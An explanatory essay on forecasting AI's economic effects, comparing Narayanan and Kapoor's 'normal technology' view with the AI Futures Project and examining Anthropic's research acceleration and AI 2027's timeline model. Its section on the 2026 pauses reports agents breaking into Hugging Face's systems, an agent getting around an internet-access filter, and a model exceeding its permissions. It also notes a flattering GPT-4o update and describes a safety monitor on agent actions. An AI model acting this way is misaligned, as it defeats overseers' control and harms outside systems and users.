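Low use of a new technology doesn't always mean that people are slow to change. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users tried them on any given day, a figure Narayanan and Kapoor found striking. But use rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, because it chooses automatically when to think. Most users had probably never made a decision about thinking models. The obstacle was having to select one from a menu, and OpenAI removed that requirement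 with a single update.

Economic indicators, Narayanan's measure for adaptation, still look ordinary. In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson found average growth, low unemployment, and rising employment and wages even for radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Ten years earlier the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan uses this example in his slides to warn against predicting effects on jobs directly from an AI capability.

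Even some people who expect very fast progress in AI accept that its economic effects are delayed. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in February 2026 that even if AI stopped improving, its economic impact "could be much greater than it is", Outlook India reports. He blamed companies' slow adoption. If he is right, companies are not yet using all that AI can already do, so its economic effects could speed up even in a year when the models hardly improve, and a large improvement in the models could have little effect that year.

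### Whether AI has to learn on the job

In response to the driving example, the AI Futures Project argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. Self-driving cars took decades because their software learns much less from each mile. The group therefore treats data efficiency (how much a system learns from a given amount of experience) as something that may improve rather than a fixed limit on the pace of progress, and it sees no reason for AI to stop at the human level.

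In the invented example of the car that needs a billion miles, software that learned a thousand times more from each mile would need a million. That saves ten doublings, which only halves the project's length, from 20 years to ten. If the software learned as efficiently as a human, there would be no wait for data, because 20 hours of driving at 30 miles an hour is 600 miles.

But a company also has to show that its car is safe, and data efficiency doesn't help much with that. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. Examiners pass a teenager after a short test because they know roughly how well teenagers who pass it go on to drive, and because one bad driver puts only one car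 at risk. Nobody has that kind of experience with a new piece of software. Regulators could accept weaker evidence that builds up much faster, such as the rate of minor crashes.

A newer objection is that companies can buy the experience they need. In *AI is not a normal technology* (September 2026), the blogger theahura proposes that AI companies pay people to be recorded doing the tasks the companies want to automate, then train the next model on the recordings. This could work well for office tasks that are much the same everywhere. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that much of what organisations know is unwritten and differs from one to another, so the learning may have to happen again in each one. Recordings of skilled workers also show few of the situations that an AI system gets into through its own mistakes. Carmakers have had recordings of human driving for years and have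 still had to do the road tests.

Newman sees the whole dispute as a contrast between *AI 2027*, in which researchers develop extremely capable AI in the relative isolation of the laboratory, and Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which every advance depends on trying things out in the world. Both could be right about different tasks. A computer can check a chess move or a mathematical proof in moments, and it can often test code, but it can't check a business strategy or a cancer treatment that way.

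It is unclear whether skill gained on tasks that are easy to check carries over to other tasks. Newman mentions the possibility that a superhuman AI programmer would also have learned to plan, notice errors and change course, and so would need little practice in other fields. If so, slow feedback in those fields would matter much less. Otherwise, a forecaster has to estimate the length of each field's feedback loop.

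### If AI improves itself

Recursive self-improvement means AI that helps to build better AI, which then does the same. The AI Futures Project expects this to begin within two to ten years of 2025, and considers it the main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that it isn't the main disagreement for them, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie largely outside the AI system, so improving the system's design doesn't remove them.

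Their example is American air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. They add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that aren't the bottleneck, since earlier software has usually sped up those parts already. If a permit takes two years and the drawings for it take a month, AI that produces the drawings in an hour saves at most a month.

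They also describe fields where faster work doesn't produce a better result. If both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents ten times faster, each may file more of them, which gives the court more to read. The AI Futures Project would answer that sufficiently capable AI could also help reform the court or speed up the permit. That is possible, but people whose jobs or powers depend on the present rules may refuse the help, however good it is. The blog post *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that many barriers would probably remain even with much better AI.

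Narayanan and Kapoor's position on this has become less clear. They wrote in 2025 that their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved, but they concede in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He also said that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

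These views are all compatible if self-improvement would change the framework, but not overnight. But they make the forecast of "decades" depend on a condition that the original essay did not seem to need. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, Narayanan said he still expects the effects to take "decades, not months or years".

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), another critique, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is a fair point, because both camps would predict small effects in 2026, so observing them provides little evidence about 2032. Better evidence would be whether the wait between a new capability and its use in the same kind of work gets shorter from one generation of models to the next.

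Newman reduces Narayanan and Kapoor's case to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast route to AI so general and capable that it escapes the pattern of past technologies. The case also depends on people choosing to keep supervising AI rather than abandoning caution to get its benefits sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction".

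A forecaster has to treat the choice to keep checking AI's work differently from the other delays, because a company can stop checking tomorrow, while a factory takes time to rebuild whatever its owner wants. A company is more likely to stop if its competitors already have. The histories of electricity and the computer offer little guidance here, since neither technology could also take over the supervision.

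## What overlapping stages do to an AI forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast a timeline of decades, and the AI Futures Project forecasts one of a few years. They disagree about the facts, but they are also forecasting different events.

### Which event to forecast

A client might ask a forecaster when a laboratory will have a system that can do a company's accounts without supervision, when a company will first rely on one, or when the country will employ noticeably fewer accountants. The capability requires only a method that works. First use also requires a product and a company willing to trust it. For the number of accountants to fall, thousands of companies have to buy the product and change how they work. A historical lag from invention to wide use covers all of these steps, so it is a poor guide to when the capability will arrive.

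Electricity took nearly 40 years to raise measured productivity, which is evidence of how long factories took to reorganise. Edison's power station worked as soon as it opened, so the delay can't help anyone predict when engineers will build a better generator.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same distinction in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Their forecast is about effects, so they don't think a disappointing model should lead more people to agree with them, or a breakthrough fewer. They also think AI capabilities are easier to predict than social effects. Their example is *What 2026 looks like*, a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about society were mostly wrong about the direction of change, which he has conceded. He is only one forecaster, though, and people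 remember his forecast because the technical part turned out well.

A forecaster can't always leave adoption out of a capability forecast. If engineers need to see how people use one version before they can build the next, the time people take to adopt the first is part of the time it takes to develop the capability.

### At work before release

AI companies' own documents describe a different order from the linear model, in which a company finishes a product before anyone uses it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, charts how much code its staff produced and marks separate dates for when they got access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview and when it was released. Anthropic's engineers were therefore using the model to build its successors before any customer had it.

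METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that unreleased models accounted for much of the recent gain in productivity. Three of them finished training between July and October.

Release dates can therefore misrepresent the pace of research. Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every four months and releases the first after one month of safety tests, the next after three and the next after five. The public sees a new model every six months and may conclude that research has slowed. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its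 old rate. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate.

Companies also keep developing a model while people use it. OpenAI said that the part of GPT-5 that selects when to use longer reasoning would keep learning from users' behaviour, including when they switched models by hand. Such feedback can cause rework too. In April 2025 OpenAI updated an earlier model, GPT-4o, partly by rewarding it for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. The updated model flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

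Even the release may not have a single date. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 to a limited set of organisations, planned to add ChatGPT subscribers over the following days, and restricted its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. A historian could date first use from any of these releases, or from the day OpenAI's own staff started working with the model.

### How much faster the research has become

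Anthropic has published more figures than its competitors on how much of its research AI does, but most of them are its own estimates. In June it reported that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it counts lines of code and not their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

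Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gives a broader measure. It estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. Claude either led or collaborated closely with staff on over 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic based these estimates on its own models' ratings of Slack messages and other internal records.

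The share of the work that Claude does doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from the tasks that people and Claude do together.

Anthropic's estimate of its speed changed during the year. In its public risk report in August, it described the gain from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less definite, with a central estimate just under a factor of two and a higher figure considered plausible. METR used figures in the confidential version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

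In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny summarises in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

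Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR gets 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and it offers two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress and weaken the case for a doubling. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, which wouldn't weaken the case.

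Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR says much of the removed material could be interpreted in more than one way. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but it leaves forecasters with a figure for the overall speed-up and little information about what contributed to it. A twofold acceleration now looks more likely than it did in August, but it isn't established.

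### Ten times the labour, twice the progress

If AI doubles the rate of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model to show why. She works at METR but did not work on its assessment.

AI models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Let c be the rate of improvement from computing power and m the rate from better methods, so that total progress is:

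g = c + m

If the two contribute equally at first and c stays the same, m has to triple for g to double. If methods account for two-thirds of progress at first, m has to rise by a factor of 2.5.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour L and experimental computing power K matter equally, so that m grows with the square root of their product:

m ∝ √(L × K)

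With K fixed, tripling m takes nine times as much labour, and doubling m takes four times as much. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff told METR that they were about 12 times as productive with the best internal model, which she notes is surprisingly close to her estimate.

The agreement isn't strong evidence, because the 12 comes from informal polls and interviews. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and for counting a missing answer as a negative one. Cotra's result also depends heavily on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour had a weight of one-third instead of one-half, tripling m would take 27 times as much labour.

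A staged forecast can overstate how much AI shortens research, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. A forecaster who hears that AI has made researchers ten times as productive may cut a two-year research stage to about ten weeks. But in Cotra's model, if computing power and methods contributed equally at first, ten times the labour only roughly doubles total progress.

Cotra nevertheless thinks these findings point to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers have projected, because better models could speed up the work that produces still better ones. If the acceleration compounds, she says, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But in her own model, ideas get harder to find, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new rate. According to The Indian Express, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks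 that would prevent further progress, but thezvi says Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### More code than finished software

Work can also pile up between one stage and the next. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

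At the top of that range, developers did 2.8 times as much coding and released 1.3 times as much software. One possible explanation is that coding was only part of the work. If s is the share of the time that coding used to take, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is:

1 / (1 − s + s / 2.8)

This equals 1.3 if coding took about 36% of the time. The rest might have gone on deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved. But the calculation treats more coding as faster coding, and developers may instead have written longer programs or started projects they never finished. The releases may also be better or worse than before.

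Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law. Anthropic says it has already run into this, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Similarly, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in important software within weeks, and the difficulty became fixing them fast enough.

These new bottlenecks may not last either. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change to its code, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website. A forecaster who uses Amdahl's law with today's figures assumes that the slow part will stay slow. That assumption is safer for legal approval than for code review.

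Choosing what to work on may be harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had made a wrong turn and asked its models to suggest a next step, without showing them what happened later. A model acting as judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models seem to be getting better at rescuing projects that have gone wrong, but directing a project is a different task.

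### The pauses of 2026

Overlapping the stages became harder for OpenAI in the summer of 2026, because some of its models proved dangerous before release. In July its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI later paused some of its training. The pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for models it meant to deploy. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

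On 20 September an agent in another training run got around a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and soon afterwards said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

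These decisions affect different forecasts. GPT-6.1 Astra already existed, so shelving it delayed its first public use and any economic effect, but not the capability. A training pause delays the next capability as well. The September pause may have delayed research too, because a company that stops its best models from using tools also takes those tools away from its researchers. When a model is both a product under test and a research assistant, one restriction can stop both testing and research.

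OpenAI set these gates itself and can remove them, so how long they last depends on its judgement and on what its competitors do. A two-week pause hardly affects a forecast measured in years, but an indefinite one could affect it a great deal. Nobody could have estimated such a pause from the development times of earlier models.

Some checks barely slow the work down. Anthropic says a monitor examines everything its agents try to do before they do it, usually within seconds. In August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. The agents can therefore go through a huge number of checks with very little delay, although the low blocking rate doesn't show how many harmful actions the monitor missed.

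An agreement between companies could slow research more than any of this. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. METR was inside Anthropic at the time and found that Anthropic's research was speeding up.

### An invented forecast

Suppose it takes two years to develop a new AI method, one year to turn it into a product, four years for companies to adopt it and eight for them to reorganise around it. A forecaster who assumes that each stage happens once, in order, would predict the capability after three years and the full economic effect after 15.

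Suppose the first version isn't good enough. The capability needs three rounds of method and product work, and the developers can start each new round only after companies have adopted the previous version. If each round takes three years and each adoption in between takes four, the capability arrives in year 17 (3 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 3). Adoption and reorganisation take another 12 years, so the full effect comes in year 29.

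| Assumptions | Capability arrives | Full economic effect |
|---|---|---|
| One round | Year 3 | Year 15 |
| Three rounds, with four years of adoption between rounds | Year 17 | Year 29 |
| Three rounds, and method and product work is ten times faster | Year 8.9 | Year 20.9 |
| As above, but the laboratory gathers feedback itself in 0.25 years | Year 1.4 | Year 13.4 |
| As above, and companies start to reorganise halfway through adoption | Year 1.4 | Year 11.4 |

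Making the method and product work ten times faster saves 8.1 years. Speeding it up further can't bring the saving above nine years, because the developers still spend eight years waiting for companies to adopt the first two versions. If they can gather the same feedback inside the laboratory, for example by having the model write code for their own staff, these waits shrink to half a year in total.

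Narayanan and Kapoor differ most from the AI Futures Project on whether developers must learn from widespread use. With fast research, the capability arrives in year 8.9 if they must and in year 1.4 if they needn't. Laboratory feedback could be much worse and still be quicker, because each extra round takes only 0.55 years and developers could go through 16 rounds before year 8.9. But more rounds won't help if the laboratory can't produce the right kind of experience at all, as with rare accidents on the road.

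The four-year wait is probably too long for many products, because developers can learn from a version before every company adopts it. If they learn enough from the first six months of use, the capability arrives in year 10 with research at its original speed and in year 1.9 with fast research. Developers get much of this benefit by releasing a model to a few customers early.

The tenfold speed-up may also be too high. If method and product work goes only twice as fast, which is closer to METR's estimate for Anthropic, three rounds with laboratory feedback take five years, and the full effect comes in year 17.

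Faster research brings the effect forward, but adoption and reorganisation still take another 12 years after the capability arrives, or ten if they overlap. The histories of electricity and computers are most useful for estimating those 12 years. The estimate could still be too long, since companies that have used the first two versions may adopt the third more quickly, and some economic effects would certainly begin before the last company had reorganised.

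### AI 2027's summed gaps

*AI 2027* included a forecast built on this kind of addition. In its *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and colleagues estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineers at an AI company do, but much faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. This is a capability forecast, so it doesn't include adoption by the rest of the economy.

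One of their methods starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR. They estimated when AI would do about as well on it as the best human experts, then listed the gaps between that result and a superhuman coder. The AI would have to handle longer tasks and larger bodies of code, work from vague instructions without ready-made tests, manage several connected projects, learn the particular work of an AI company, and become faster and cheaper. They added another gap for difficulties they hadn't thought of.

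They estimated a range of possible lengths for each gap. A computer simulation drew one length for each gap, added them up, and allowed for AI speeding up research along the way. It repeated this many times to give a range of dates.

Simulation is better than adding up the median length of each gap. Suppose there are two gaps, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking six. Each median is one year, so adding them gives two. But if the gaps are independent, there is only a 36% chance that both are short, and the median total is seven years. If a shared cause makes both gaps short or both long, there is a 60% chance that the total is two years, so the median is two. The average total is six years in both cases. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how the gaps depend on each other as well as how long each one is.

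Engineers close such gaps in parallel. A new model may be better at long tasks, large programs and vague instructions all at once. The forecast dealt with this by making most milestones cumulative, so each gap was the *extra* time needed after the AI had reached the previous milestone. Gaps that meet this definition add up correctly even if work on them overlaps.

But the definition makes the gaps hard to estimate. Suppose models need 12 more months to handle large programs and nine to handle vague instructions, and engineers are working on both now. The gap for vague instructions is then zero, because the engineers will have solved that problem by the time they finish with large programs. Somebody who looks at how slowly models are improving at each skill could easily add the two times and get 21 months, which would make the forecast too late. An obstacle missing from the list would make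 it too early. The allowance for unknown difficulties helps correct for missing obstacles, but its size has to be a guess.

The best-known criticism concerned a different part of the forecast. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous writer titotal objected to its treatment of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it can complete at some rate of success. In one version of the forecast, the horizon doubles repeatedly and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D months, even infinitely many doublings take only:

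D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = D / (1 − 0.9) = 10D

If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The starting point hardly matters, so the forecast depends largely on the choice of curve. titotal argued that there was too little evidence for that curve.

They expected something like it because people who can manage a one-year project can often manage a five-year one, which takes few new skills. If the same is true of AI, its horizon should at some point rise very quickly. This supports a curve that gets steeper, but it doesn't show that each doubling will take exactly 10% less time, or that the steepening has begun.

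Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, which added up a list of gaps. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced it with one that tracks the growth of computing power, research labour and AI's ability to code and choose experiments, each of which affects the others. Partly automated coding therefore speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The new model initially gave later dates, mainly because the project assumed that AI would help researchers less before that point.

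This fits better with the group's own description of AI research. AI Futures Project writers had agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that automation would increase gradually, with no sudden moment when self-improvement begins, though they expected the increase to become extremely fast. But a forecaster who replaces fixed gaps with feedback still has to guess how much more research a given amount of AI labour produces and how quickly ideas get harder to find, and small changes in these guesses can move the result by years.

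Anthropic's recent acceleration is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, according to thezvi. That counts against critics who thought the scenario's early steps were far too fast. It isn't much evidence for the original forecast, which added up gaps to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive. In October 2026, METR's staff found that people were still directing the research.
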